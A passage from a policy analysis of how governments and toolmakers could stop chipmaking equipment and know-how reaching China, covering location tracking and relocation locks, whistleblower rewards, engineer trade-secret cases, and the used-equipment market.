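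A lost connection would not reveal the movement of a machine that was already switched off. ASML would have noticed the loss when the owner retired the machine and recorded a good reason for it, so it would receive no new signal if the machine left the country two years later. A motion sensor with its own battery could help, but someone would have to replace the battery. The toolmaker could also inspect the machine from time to time or demand proof of its destruction. ASML's statement that none of the 26 decommissioned machines is in China is therefore only as reliable as its records of where they went, which depend partly on the second-hand trade.

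A retired EUV machine would probably not make many chips in China, because its new owner would lack ASML's software support and spare parts. But it would be very useful as a source of components and as an example for engineers to copy. A software licence would not prevent either use, because neither requires switching the machine on.

Loose modules are the hardest to follow. When an engineer replaces a worn-out module, the machine keeps working and stays connected. If the module has an electronic serial number, the control computer can record the replacement, but not whether the old module went to a repair centre, a scrapyard or a dealer. Monitoring the machine is therefore least effective against the best-documented form of diversion. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen team used parts from older ASML machines. ASML could have an accurate list of every complete EUV machine without knowing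 about those parts.

Toolmakers could extend the list to important modules by giving each one a protected digital identity and programming the machine to accept only modules they had approved for it. Phone makers already do something similar with screens and batteries. These checks would make a stolen module harder to use in another ASML machine, but they would not stop engineers from studying it or building its mirrors and motors into their own machine.

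### Machine tools that lock after a move

The closest industrial precedent is machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes. Governments control exports of the best ones because they can make parts for missiles, submarines and uranium centrifuges. Japan has been especially sensitive about these exports since 1987, when it emerged that Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers.

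Several manufacturers have responded by fitting relocation detectors. DMG Mori, a German-Japanese company, warns in its catalogues that its machines may have a function that disables them after a move. Owners who want to sell or move such a machine must contact the company in advance. The machine will not work at the new site until DMG Mori is satisfied that the move is legitimate, and the company will refuse to restart it if doing so might break export law.

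This arrangement needs no permanent connection. When the detector registers a move, the control system locks, and the owner has to ask the manufacturer to release it. The manufacturer does not need to know where the machine has gone or watch thousands of machines for interruptions, because the owner must give a new address to get the machine working again. The lock also inconveniences honest owners, since a machine may lock after they move it across their own workshop.

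It is hard to tell how much diversion the detectors have prevented. Ukrainian researchers have found many Japanese, German and Taiwanese machine tools in Russian arms factories, but that does not show that the detectors failed. Some of the machines arrived before the present sanctions, some may never have had a detector, and others may have gone directly to the wrong user. A detector does not help if the buyer gives a false purpose but installs the machine at the agreed address, because the machine is not moved afterwards.

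A lock might work better on a lithography machine than on a machine tool. Workshops often replace the control systems of old machine tools with ones from another supplier, which may remove the lock. Writing new control software for an immersion lithography machine would be a major engineering project, because the software has to move a wafer and a mask in step to within a few nanometres while correcting for heat in the lens. This is perhaps not impossible for a state programme with former ASML employees.

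Toolmakers would find the lock less useful in other respects. Lithography machines travel in sections, so each section might need its own detector. False alarms would also be much more expensive than in a metal workshop. If an earthquake locked every immersion machine in a Taiwanese fab, production would stop until ASML released them. A sensible design would give the owner a grace period to show that the machine was still in place.

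### Location checks for AI chips

Unlike lithography machines, AI chips are small and numerous, and their maker does not service them on site. In a data centre, however, they usually have a fast network connection. In 2024 Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed using that connection to check where a chip is.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than:

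d = v × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the maximum distance, v is the speed of the signal, t is the total time and p is the shortest time the chip needs to sign the number. Dividing by two accounts for the return journey.

If a server in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, receives a chip's reply after 3 milliseconds of round-trip travel time, the chip is within 300 kilometres. That rules out Shenzhen, about 750 kilometres away, but not Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast roughly 220 kilometres from Hsinchu. Ruling out Fuzhou would require a reply within about 2.2 milliseconds, or less if the signal might have travelled by radio, which is faster than fibre. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location further.

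A cheat can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a distant chip cannot seem closer than it is unless somebody has copied its secret key. But a chip in a permitted country can seem too far away if its connection is slow, because every additional millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The server can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted country only when the connection is good, and otherwise someone has to investigate.

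In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that data-centre operators can choose to install to see the condition and location of their chips. Reuters reported that the software could use signal delay to estimate which country a chip is in. A smuggler would not install it, so its main use is to let honest customers prove that they still have the chips they bought.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location-verification mechanism in advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill does not specify a verification technique, and it covers chips but not the machines that make them.

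Much of the method would carry over to lithography machines, including the secret key, the trusted servers and the arithmetic. But a chip answers the server with the same silicon that performs the valuable calculations. In a lithography machine, an ordinary computer worth very little compared with the optics would answer, so the test would locate only that computer. To locate the whole machine, the toolmaker would have to tie the computer to the lens, the wafer stage and the light source, so that it could sign only when they were present and working.

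The case for remote checks is also weaker for EUV machines than for AI chips. Nobody can regularly visit every AI chip, but there are only a few hundred EUV machines, and ASML's engineers already visit every working one. A signed photograph of the serial number, taken during routine maintenance, may be cheaper and more convincing than a network of timing servers. Remote checks would be more useful for immersion machines, because there are many more of them and they can run for long periods without their maker's help.

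### A mandate for chipmaking equipment

If BIS adopted the location-tracking mandate that the Select Committee wants, the most sensible starting point would be the immersion machines that toolmakers can still legally sell to China. These machines are expensive and fairly few, and Chinese fabs cannot easily replace them. Etching and deposition machines would be harder to cover because a fab needs many more of them, from several toolmakers.

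A tracking requirement for new equipment would not cover the machines that Chinese fabs already own. Toolmakers could add tracking to some of them through software updates or during repairs. But owners with something to hide could refuse the updates and use independent repairers, so the most suspect machines would probably be the last to be tracked.

The larger difficulty is that equipment can contribute to forbidden production without being moved. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC had used a bridge for carrying wafers to connect a fab on the Entity List to an unlisted building next to it. A machine in the unlisted building could process wafers for the listed fab while reporting its correct location. An NXT:1980i could also switch from making car chips to making AI processors without being moved. To detect either, BIS would need to know what the machine was doing,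 which is why the Committee also asked for inspections of fabs.

A machine could supply some of this information itself. Its records show how often it exposed each layer and how accurately it aligned the patterns, and repeated exposures with very tight alignment would suggest advanced chips. But fabs want to keep these records secret, since they could help a competitor estimate output, yield and the details of a process that cost billions to develop. Location reveals much less. A rule could limit the report to a serial number, a place and a time, though customers would have to trust that the toolmaker collected nothing else.

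Fabs also have good reasons to isolate their machines from the internet. In August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's factories after staff installed software on a new machine without scanning it first. TSMC initially estimated the damage at about 3 percent of its revenue for the quarter. Requiring an outside connection to every important machine would create another route for such an attack. Timing checks would need that connection to be fairly direct, because each security gateway adds delay.

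The machine-tool approach would suit isolated fabs better because a motion detector and an expiring licence need no permanent connection. A service engineer could renew the licence on site after checking the serial number. The toolmaker would learn about a move later than it would through a network, but often soon enough, since installing a lithography machine takes months.

An expiring licence is also a form of remote shutdown, and buyers will see it that way. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and had reassured Dutch officials that it could. Such a function might stop an army from using machines it had captured. A Chinese chipmaker with an immersion machine would have to consider whether the US or Dutch government might order ASML to switch the machine off, even if the chipmaker had followed every rule.

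The Chinese government has already objected to the equivalent for chips. In July 2025, after American legislators had called for tracking, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had none, and its security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would invite hackers and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but the technical objection is sound, because anyone who stole the shutdown keys could stop every machine that accepted them.

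Customers also have to worry about the manufacturer. In 2023 Polish security researchers said they had found code in trains built by Newag that disabled them after they had stood in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied responsibility. The case gave buyers a reason to distrust location locks. The researchers had also got the trains running again, which showed that skilled outsiders can remove such locks when they have the machine in front of them and plenty of time.

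Remote locks have nevertheless worked against thieves. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and sent some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the dealer's staff tracked the machines by satellite positioning and locked them remotely. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters, but CNN's source thought they were looking for someone to bypass the locks and said they could still sell the machines for parts.

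## Insiders: recruited sources, paid whistleblowers and departing engineers

A location device can show that a machine has moved, but not who arranged the sale or whether they knew it was illegal. Investigators usually learn that from people, as they did in the New Jersey chip case.

The proposals lump together insiders whom governments would treat quite differently. A recruited source secretly passes information to an intelligence or police agency, often for years, and takes instructions about what to find out. Whistleblowers report violations on their own initiative, sometimes for a reward. When engineers leave for China, the government instead wants to keep them from taking information with them. The same person can belong to more than one of these groups, since an engineer approached by a Chinese recruiter could also report the approach.

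### What a source could see

A source in a toolmaker's sales or logistics department could see orders, serial numbers, delivery addresses and requests for spare parts. Such a source would be most valuable when the toolmaker itself was breaking the rules. Someone who handled Applied Materials' orders for SMIC could have told BIS in March 2021 what the agency later had to piece together from internal documents. But the same person would learn very little about an old machine after a customer had sold it to a broker.

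A source at Carl Zeiss could find out how many EUV mirrors the company had made, repaired and rejected, and whether anyone other than ASML had tried to buy one. Since the Shenzhen team is short of good optics, even one missing mirror would matter. But Zeiss is only one of about 5,000 companies that supply ASML. Many of the others make valves, cables or motors that also have innocent uses, and no agency could place a source in every company.

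A broker knows the seller, the price and the next buyer, but in a chain of intermediaries may not know who will end up with the goods.

Only someone at the Chinese buyer could see what happens to the equipment after it arrives. The Shenzhen laboratory's false names, separate teams and phone restrictions limit what any one employee can learn or pass on. The most useful source there might be a purchasing clerk rather than an engineer, because the clerk could name the seller, the intermediary and the bank. A graduate who takes apart a lens assembly may have no idea how it reached the laboratory.

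### Asking an allied company or spying on it

Brunel wants intelligence assets inside ASML and Zeiss, but a government can also ask these companies for help. A cooperating company can search its whole order book, while a source sees only what their job allows and may be caught looking at more. The company can also explain what it finds, whereas a source who copied a list of parts sent to China might not know which were ordinary spares for machines the Dutch government had licensed.

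Companies have their own reasons to help catch thieves and smugglers. Nvidia and Supermicro reported a suspicious server order to the authorities, and the Dutch chipmaker NXP helped prosecutors convict a former employee who had passed files to Russia. But companies have less reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. The American officials who told Bloomberg that ASML was not acting in good faith would presumably not be satisfied with a list ASML had compiled.

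But secret placement is a poor answer to that distrust. The Dutch authorities can investigate a Dutch company with legal powers that a foreign spy lacks, and a court can use what they find. American officials could show Dutch officials the evidence they considered too sensitive to publish. If the Americans instead recruited an ASML engineer and the Dutch found out, the damage could easily exceed the value of the information. In July 2014 the German government told the CIA's station chief to leave after investigators discovered that an employee of Germany's foreign intelligence service had been selling documents to the Americans. The United States needs the Dutch government to license exports, inspect companies and prosecute smugglers, so it has a lot to lose from a similar quarrel over ASML.

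A secret source would make more sense in a front company or a broker that exists mainly to evade controls. Such a business would not answer questions honestly, and asking them would warn it to destroy its records.

### The CIA's experience in China

The CIA has been openly trying to recruit Chinese officials. In May 2025 it released two Mandarin-language videos on social media, according to EurAsian Times' *A Decade After Its Biggest Intelligence Disasters, U.S. Initiates A New Drive*. One shows an official whose superiors take credit for his work, and the other shows a senior official who fears he will disappear in a purge. Both men decide to contact the agency. The CIA asked for people with information on technology, among other subjects, and directed them to a site on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

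These appeals could reach people no American officer would ever meet, such as an accountant at a company that buys lithography parts. They also attract cranks, fraudsters and Chinese counterintelligence officers posing as volunteers. The agency has to work out who is genuine without meeting anyone, and the more questions it asks, the longer a real volunteer is at risk of being caught.

Sources who are exposed can be imprisoned or killed. Between 2010 and 2012, Chinese authorities imprisoned or executed 18 to 20 CIA sources, according to a New York Times investigation that EurAsian Times recounts. Foreign Policy later put the number at 30 or more. By one account, the authorities shot a suspected informant in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building.

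Investigators never settled on a single cause. Some suspected a traitor inside the CIA, while others thought the Chinese had broken into the system the agency used to communicate with its sources. In 2010, Chinese intelligence officers offered Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, $100,000 and support for life. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring with Chinese intelligence. Both explanations are discouraging for a potential source in Shenzhen, who could take every sensible precaution and still die because of a mistake or betrayal at the CIA.

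China also rewards people who report spies. Since 2017 the Beijing authorities have offered up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a useful tip, so a source has to worry about colleagues and neighbours as well as investigators. In March 2025 China's security ministry announced that a court had sentenced a former engineer at a research institute to death for selling secrets to foreign agencies.

The CIA may still be able to recruit a source in China's chip industry. A good one could be extremely valuable, as Farewell was. He was a Soviet officer who exposed Moscow's technology collection in the early 1980s, and the Soviet Union later executed him. But designing export enforcement around such people would be unwise. An agency may need years to find one. If it then acts on a report that only three employees could have written, it may expose the source, so it may have to let a shipment go through.

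### How a whistleblower reward would work

Insiders have to do less under a reward programme than as recruited sources. They report a violation and hand over any evidence they already have, but need not stay in their jobs to collect more. The main American proposal is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would cover violations of US export rules for chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let people report through a secure BIS website. They could do so anonymously, including through a lawyer, and foreigners would be eligible for rewards. The information must be new to the Commerce Department, come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and be offered without a request from any government official. The last condition separates the programme from espionage, because a source could not claim a reward for a document that an intelligence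 officer had asked them to find.

The Commerce Department would then have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible. If so, it would have to open a formal investigation and update the whistleblower at least every 90 days, though it could leave out anything sensitive. It could bar people who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible.

If the information led to a fine, the whistleblower could receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collected. To be paid, they would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury and might have to give up anonymity.

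BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so whistleblower rewards could be large. For an illegal sale of a $42 million lithography machine, the maximum fine would be $84 million and the reward $8.4 million to $25.2 million. If a whistleblower had exposed Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC, the reward would have been $25 million to $76 million. Reuters found that Chinese signing bonuses for chip specialists start at as much as $700,000, but even an $8.4 million reward is twelve times that. However, a recruit can count on the bonus, while a whistleblower may wait years and get nothing.

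The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes an earlier version of the bill, which paid rewards only for penalties above $1 million. The Senate dropped that threshold, which could encourage tips about illegal sales of spare parts. Illegally selling a $200,000 vacuum component would normally lead to a fine well below $1 million, but the seller might also have supplied other parts of a prototype.

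An employer could not dismiss, demote or harass a whistleblower for making a lawful report. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in a US court for reinstatement, legal costs and twice the lost pay. BIS would have to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, but could share it with other agencies, including foreign police, and might have to disclose it to the accused company in a public case.

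### Gaps in the bill

The restrictions on who can be paid fit some export cases badly. The bill would generally exclude people who learned of a violation through compliance or internal audit work. At Applied Materials, the compliance staff who approved the South Korean route knew more about it than almost anyone. A staff member who had doubts could still qualify 120 days after raising the matter with a supervisor or senior compliance officer, but an immersion machine already in transit could reach a Chinese fab well before then.

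Another exception covers people who reasonably believe that they must report at once to prevent "significant financial harm". That wording suits fraud against investors, but the main harm from a diverted lithography machine is to national security, and the seller may be making a large profit.

The bill also leaves unclear how informants would be rewarded in cases that end in a seizure. Its opening provision offers rewards for information that leads to fines or the forfeiture of property, but the formula for calculating a reward covers only fines. If BIS seized a machine from a shell company that had no money to pay a fine, the informant might receive nothing, even if the seizure prevented a serious diversion.

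Whistleblowers can earn a US reward only for exposing a violation of US law. A resold German part or a Japanese component may be subject only to the export law of the country it came from. An insider who revealed where the Shenzhen prototype's parts came from might therefore expose crimes in the Netherlands or Japan but no violation that BIS could fine. Neither country pays comparable rewards for export tips.

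Congress has not enacted the programme. A House committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, and the Senate passed its own version unanimously on 20 May (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The last recorded action on the Senate bill, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, is that the House is holding it "at the desk", waiting for the leadership to schedule a vote. In July, senators added three other chip bills, but not this one, to a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, according to an article republished by Senator Banks's office (2026). If the House does not pass the bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

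Informants have one existing option, a reward programme run by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations. BIS has encouraged people with export information to apply there. But IAPS notes that a civil penalty from BIS does not count towards a FinCEN reward, and that many export violations have no clear connection to money laundering or sanctions. The Applied Materials settlement with BIS would probably not have qualified.

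### What the SEC's programme suggests

Much of the bill's design comes from a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme that has paid whistleblowers in financial cases for more than a decade. IAPS credits that programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties. It also cites research, which it describes as limited, suggesting that the programme has reduced accounting fraud and insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance departments.

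The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 financial year but paid only 48 people, who received more than $60 million in total, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It refused rewards to 275 others. In 2024 it paid 47 people more than $255 million, according to the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen, so a few large cases can greatly change the total. One person in 2025 saved investigators a lot of time by explaining complicated transactions, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

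Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in a year. BIS would receive far fewer, since export control is a much smaller field than the stock market, but even a twentieth of the SEC's total would be about 1,350 a year. That is more than five every working day, each with a 60-day deadline. IAPS expects a reward programme to produce better leads as well as more of them, which is plausible if the tips come with invoices and serial numbers. It also notes that BIS's funding rose by 23 percent for 2026. Without the staff to read the tips, BIS might take two months to reach a report about a machine due to ship the following week.

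Fines from whistleblower cases would go into a fund that pays for the programme. Annual BIS penalties have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion since 2011, with a median of $29 million. After paying outstanding rewards, BIS could spend money from the fund on general enforcement. IAPS warned that this arrangement could tempt BIS to impose unjust penalties to raise revenue, but the U.S. Senate kept it.

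Rewards might expose diversion earlier. The most damaging known failure involved chips that TSMC made for Huawei through front companies. TechInsights, an electronics analysis company, discovered it before TSMC or BIS did, when it took apart a Huawei product and recognised TSMC's work, and TSMC had shipped millions of chips by the time it reported the violation, according to Lawfare. Somebody at the front companies must have known sooner. There is some evidence that people in the trade will talk. IAPS reports that in March 2025 an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people in a case involving $390 million worth of AI servers. That informant apparently came forward without an American reward, so rewards may matter most for people who have more to lose.

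### Informants inside China

China was among the five foreign countries from which the SEC received the most tips in 2025. At least some people there are evidently willing to report to an American agency. But reporting misleading accounts at a company listed in New York is much less dangerous than reporting on a secret state laboratory.

The Senate's text would allow payments to most informants in China. It disqualifies individuals on US sanctions lists or the Entity List, but not ordinary employees of listed companies, who are not personally listed. Information obtained by breaking US federal or state criminal law is also generally ineligible. Breaking Chinese law does not invalidate a claim, so an engineer could be eligible for payment even if China regards the disclosure as espionage.

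The bill's protections would be almost useless to that engineer, because a US court cannot make a Shenzhen laboratory rehire him or make China release him from prison. He might have to identify himself to several American officials to collect the reward, and the payment could expose him. The safest time to report would be after leaving China for good.

The reward may also be impossible to collect for the most important tips. A Chinese laboratory with no assets in the United States would probably not pay its fine, leaving the informant with 30 percent of nothing. An informant in China would do better to report a supplier that knowingly helped the laboratory and is American or has American business. That would still help enforcement, because BIS can punish such a company. But the programme would work best for people outside China, such as freight agents in Malaysia, accountants in Singapore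 and employees of the toolmakers.

To get reports from inside the laboratory itself, the US government will have to offer sources something closer to what an intelligence service offers a defector, including secure communication and a way for their families to leave the country. It should not advertise the whistleblower website as equivalent.

### What engineers have taken

Cases of stolen chipmaking secrets show how engineers carry know-how away, but they do not all lead to China.

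Former employees of Brion, an ASML subsidiary that makes software to correct distortions in printed circuit patterns, founded XTAL in California in 2014. One of them also started a related company in Beijing. ASML sued XTAL, and its lawyers told the court that one engineer had taken all two million lines of source code for an important program. A jury found against XTAL in November 2018, and in 2019 the court awarded ASML $845 million. XTAL had already filed for bankruptcy, so ASML obtained most of XTAL's intellectual property but could expect little of the money. ASML rejected a Dutch newspaper's description of the affair as Chinese espionage. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that the culprits had several nationalities and had been trying to sell a competing product to Samsung.

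In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. Bloomberg reported that the data came from a system where ASML keeps technical information about its machines. The company told the authorities that the theft might have broken export rules, but said the theft was not important to the business. In October the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the former employee had gone to work for Huawei. No prosecution has become public.

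In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced German Aksenov, a Russian who had worked for ASML and NXP, to three years in prison for computer intrusion and for giving technical assistance to Russia in breach of EU sanctions. He had used Google Drive and Telegram to share chipmaking files, according to the law firm Duane Morris' summary of the judgment, *Netherlands* (2025). The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks. Reuters (2025) reported that the court shortened his sentence because there was no evidence that anyone had paid him.

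Chen Li-ming, an engineer, left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron and persuaded former colleagues to give him information about TSMC's 2 nm process. He wanted to help his new employer sell TSMC more equipment. On 27 April 2026, a court in Taiwan sentenced him to ten years in prison. AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) quotes the court's finding that he had acted to improve his own job performance. Three other former TSMC employees received prison terms. The court fined the subsidiary NT$150 million ($4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The ruling was open to appeal.

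Chen's sentence was more than three times as long as Aksenov's, although Chen's information went to a Japanese supplier that already worked closely with TSMC, and Aksenov's went to a country at war. Taiwan treats leaks of its leading chip processes as a national security matter, whoever receives them.

All four cases involved files or other recorded information, which companies can sometimes trace. TSMC said it discovered the leak through routine monitoring. The Shenzhen recruits are a harder problem because much of what they know was never recorded.

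### How companies and governments limit the loss

Companies can begin by giving each engineer access only to the information his or her work requires, and by checking for unusual downloads. This is the least intrusive measure, and it would apply to everyone. However, a lithography machine is a single system, so an engineer who lacks information about the neighbouring module may take longer to find a fault. ASML also employs well over a thousand people in China, who need technical documents to service the machines it legally sold there.

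In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. They said that one former Samsung engineer had copied hundreds of process steps by hand, a method that would not have set off a download alarm.

A non-compete clause can delay an engineer's move to a rival until some of the knowledge is out of date. But California, where Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have their headquarters, enforces almost no such clauses. Elsewhere, the clauses usually must have a time limit. Liang Mong-song, one of TSMC's leading researchers, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, where he led the development of its advanced processes.

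Such clauses are even weaker against a secret laboratory abroad. ASML would have to learn that a former employee was working in Shenzhen under a false name, and then persuade a Chinese court to stop the work. Reuters reported that European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track former employees, and that confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce across borders.

Many of the Shenzhen recruits had recently retired, so a simpler remedy may be for a toolmaker to pay its most knowledgeable retirees to remain available as advisers and take no other work in the field. Paying 100 of them €150,000 a year for three years would cost €45 million, a small sum for ASML, whose annual sales exceed €30 billion. Some people would refuse, and a few might take both salaries, but the others would have a good reason to turn down a bonus and, in some cases, a housing subsidy from Shenzhen.

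Taiwan relies much more on the state. Since 2022 its National Security Act has allowed courts to imprison people for up to 12 years for passing core technologies to foreign powers. People who work on such technologies with substantial government funding need permission to travel to China, both during the job and for a time after they leave. In 2021 the labour ministry told recruitment companies to remove advertisements for jobs in China, and in March 2025 investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, for illegally poaching engineers.

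South Korea keeps a list of national core technologies and raised the penalties for taking them abroad in 2025. It also lets companies in strategic industries sign contracts with designated experts that restrict their moves to foreign competitors. In 2023 a South Korean court imprisoned former employees of SEMES, Samsung's chipmaking-equipment subsidiary, for using its designs to build wafer-cleaning machines for Chinese customers. Police still counted 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, 20 of them to China. That was more than the year before, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Severe penalties do not deter everyone, but South Korea would probably have lost more technology without them.

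The United States has tried to restrict expertise by nationality. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American goods are involved. ASML responded by telling its American employees to stop serving customers there. The rule worked quickly because people did not want to risk prosecution at home. It does not bind a Dutch engineer with the same knowledge, and someone determined to work in a secret laboratory may ignore it.

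### Surveillance and the China Initiative

Brunel would go beyond these measures and put current and former ASML employees under surveillance if they seemed "pro-Chinese". Even without the legal difficulties, this would be impractical. Security services often estimate that it takes 20 to 30 officers to watch one person around the clock. Watching 100 retired engineers would therefore take 2,000 to 3,000 officers, roughly the number of people who work for the Dutch general intelligence service.

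An agency would therefore need some way of choosing whom to watch, and "pro-Chinese" could easily come to mean "born in China". Suppose a company has 3,000 employees of Chinese origin, ten of whom would carry secrets abroad. If a screening method identified nine of those ten and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the others, it would produce about 159 suspects, 150 of them innocent. (The figures are invented, and a real method would almost certainly be less accurate.) Such screening would also have missed Aksenov, who was Russian, and would have given no reason to flag Chen, who was helping a Japanese company.

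The US Department of Justice's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was supposed to concentrate on economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but it increasingly pursued academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding or positions. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases with 148 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

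Several prominent cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. When Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative, he said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception that the Justice Department treated people with ties to China differently.

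The programme may have helped China to recruit. In a 2023 study, Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose after it began, many of them to China. In their survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving. The pandemic and worsening relations between the two countries probably contributed, so the study cannot show how many would have stayed without the programme. Still, a Dutch programme that drove even a few dozen experienced ASML engineers to Shenzhen would worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

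An agency can reasonably investigate an employee of any background who copies files without a work reason, hides a second job or lies about contact with a recruiter. It also needs Chinese-born engineers to come forward, because they are the ones Chinese recruiters approach. Two ASML employees of Chinese origin told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had contacted them from as early as 2020. If such employees expect that reporting an approach will make them suspects, they are more likely to delete the recruiter's message.

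## Monitoring the market for used machines and parts

A tracker in a used machine helps only if investigators hear about the sale before the machine ships, and they cannot count on an insider to tell them. Brunel therefore proposes that intelligence agencies secretly watch the market for used ASML machines. Much of that market is on public websites, so machines for sale are fairly easy to find. Finding out who is really buying them is harder, especially as nearly all the sales are legal.

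### How a machine leaves a fab

A fab usually sells a machine because it is switching to a newer process or closing a production line, and the machine may have many years of use left.

Sometimes another chipmaker buys the equipment directly. In November 2026, Samsung reportedly agreed to sell about 300 machines from a closed factory to DB Group, another South Korean company (Wang, 2026, *Samsung reportedly sells 300 chipmaking tools to DB Group*). The factory made chips on 200 mm wafers, whereas advanced fabs use 300 mm ones. Samsung plans to close its two remaining 200 mm factories by the end of 2030, according to Eastmoney's *三星出售8英寸晶圆代工厂半导体设备* (2026), so more old machines are likely to come up for sale.

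More often the seller uses a broker, who either buys and stores the machine or finds a buyer for a fee. Several brokers may advertise the same machine. Banks and leasing companies also sell equipment, typically when a lease ends or a borrower fails to pay. Reuters' sources said international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment. MarketPublishers' *Global Second-hand Semiconductor Equipment Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2024-2030* lists Sumitomo Mitsui Finance and Leasing among the main companies in the trade.

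The original maker may also take the machine back, replace worn parts, update the software and sell it again. ASML, KLA and Lam Research are among the main refurbishers, and the three largest companies have about 40 percent of this business, according to Sharefair's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Refurbishment Market Insights Forecast to 2030*. They compete with independent refurbishers such as SurplusGLOBAL of South Korea, which the market-research firm QYResearch names as a leading provider. The maker knows where a machine is going when it handles the resale itself, but if an independent company resells the machine, the maker may hear about the new owner only if that owner asks for help.

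An unwanted machine can be worth more when sold for parts. SurplusGLOBAL has built a 43,000-square-metre site in Yongin, near Seoul, with one floor for displaying and selling parts, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *세계 최대 반도체 중고장비·부품 마켓, 용인서 문 연다*. Its online marketplace already lists about 60,000 parts, and the company wants to reach 100,000 by the end of 2026. About 100 companies have registered as sellers. Most of their customers have an ordinary need for parts, because the maker has stopped supporting an old machine and a single missing part can halt a whole production line.

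### The size of the trade

Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the used-tool market. *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Namdar and Saénz, 2024), a study sponsored by the US government, cites an estimate of at least $10 billion a year and reports that used sales have historically been worth 5 to 10 percent of new ones. Sales of new equipment reached a record $36.55 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the trade association SEMI cited in *AI chip race sends semiconductor equipment sales to record US$36.55 billion* (Li, 2026). At that rate, new sales would be about $146 billion a year, and the historical share would put used sales between $7 billion and $15 billion.

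Market-research firms disagree widely about the size of the used-equipment market. QYResearch's *Global Used Semiconductor Equipment Market Insights, Forecast to 2030* puts it at $3.97 billion in 2023, and DIResearch's *Global Used Semiconductor Equipment Market Research Report* estimates $4.63 billion for 2025. MarketPublishers starts its forecast from about $9.6 billion. Sharefair estimates that refurbishment alone was worth $6.4 billion in 2024, more than QYResearch's figure for the whole used market the year before. The firms are probably counting different things, since a fab may pay to refurbish a machine it keeps.

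China's share is just as uncertain. QYResearch attributes $1.04 billion of used-equipment sales to China, or 26 percent, while Sharefair puts China's share of the refurbishment market at nearly 58 percent. In 2021 Nikkei Asia quoted a source at a Japanese leasing company who thought almost 90 percent of the used machines sold in Japan were going to China. Most of this equipment is probably unrelated to AI chips, because 200 mm machines make up 79 percent of the refurbishment market.

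Typical prices are hard to give because many traders keep them secret. The Nikkei article mentioned machines selling for 100 million yen, then about $940,000, that had been practically worthless a few years earlier. At the low end of the market, Namdar and Saénz mention components worth a few hundred dollars. Immersion DUV machines are at the high end. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese customers bought about 90 new ones in 2024 for $5 billion to $7 billion, or $56 million to $78 million each. Even at half that price, the payment for a used one would be large enough for a bank to ask questions.

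### What Chinese buyers have obtained

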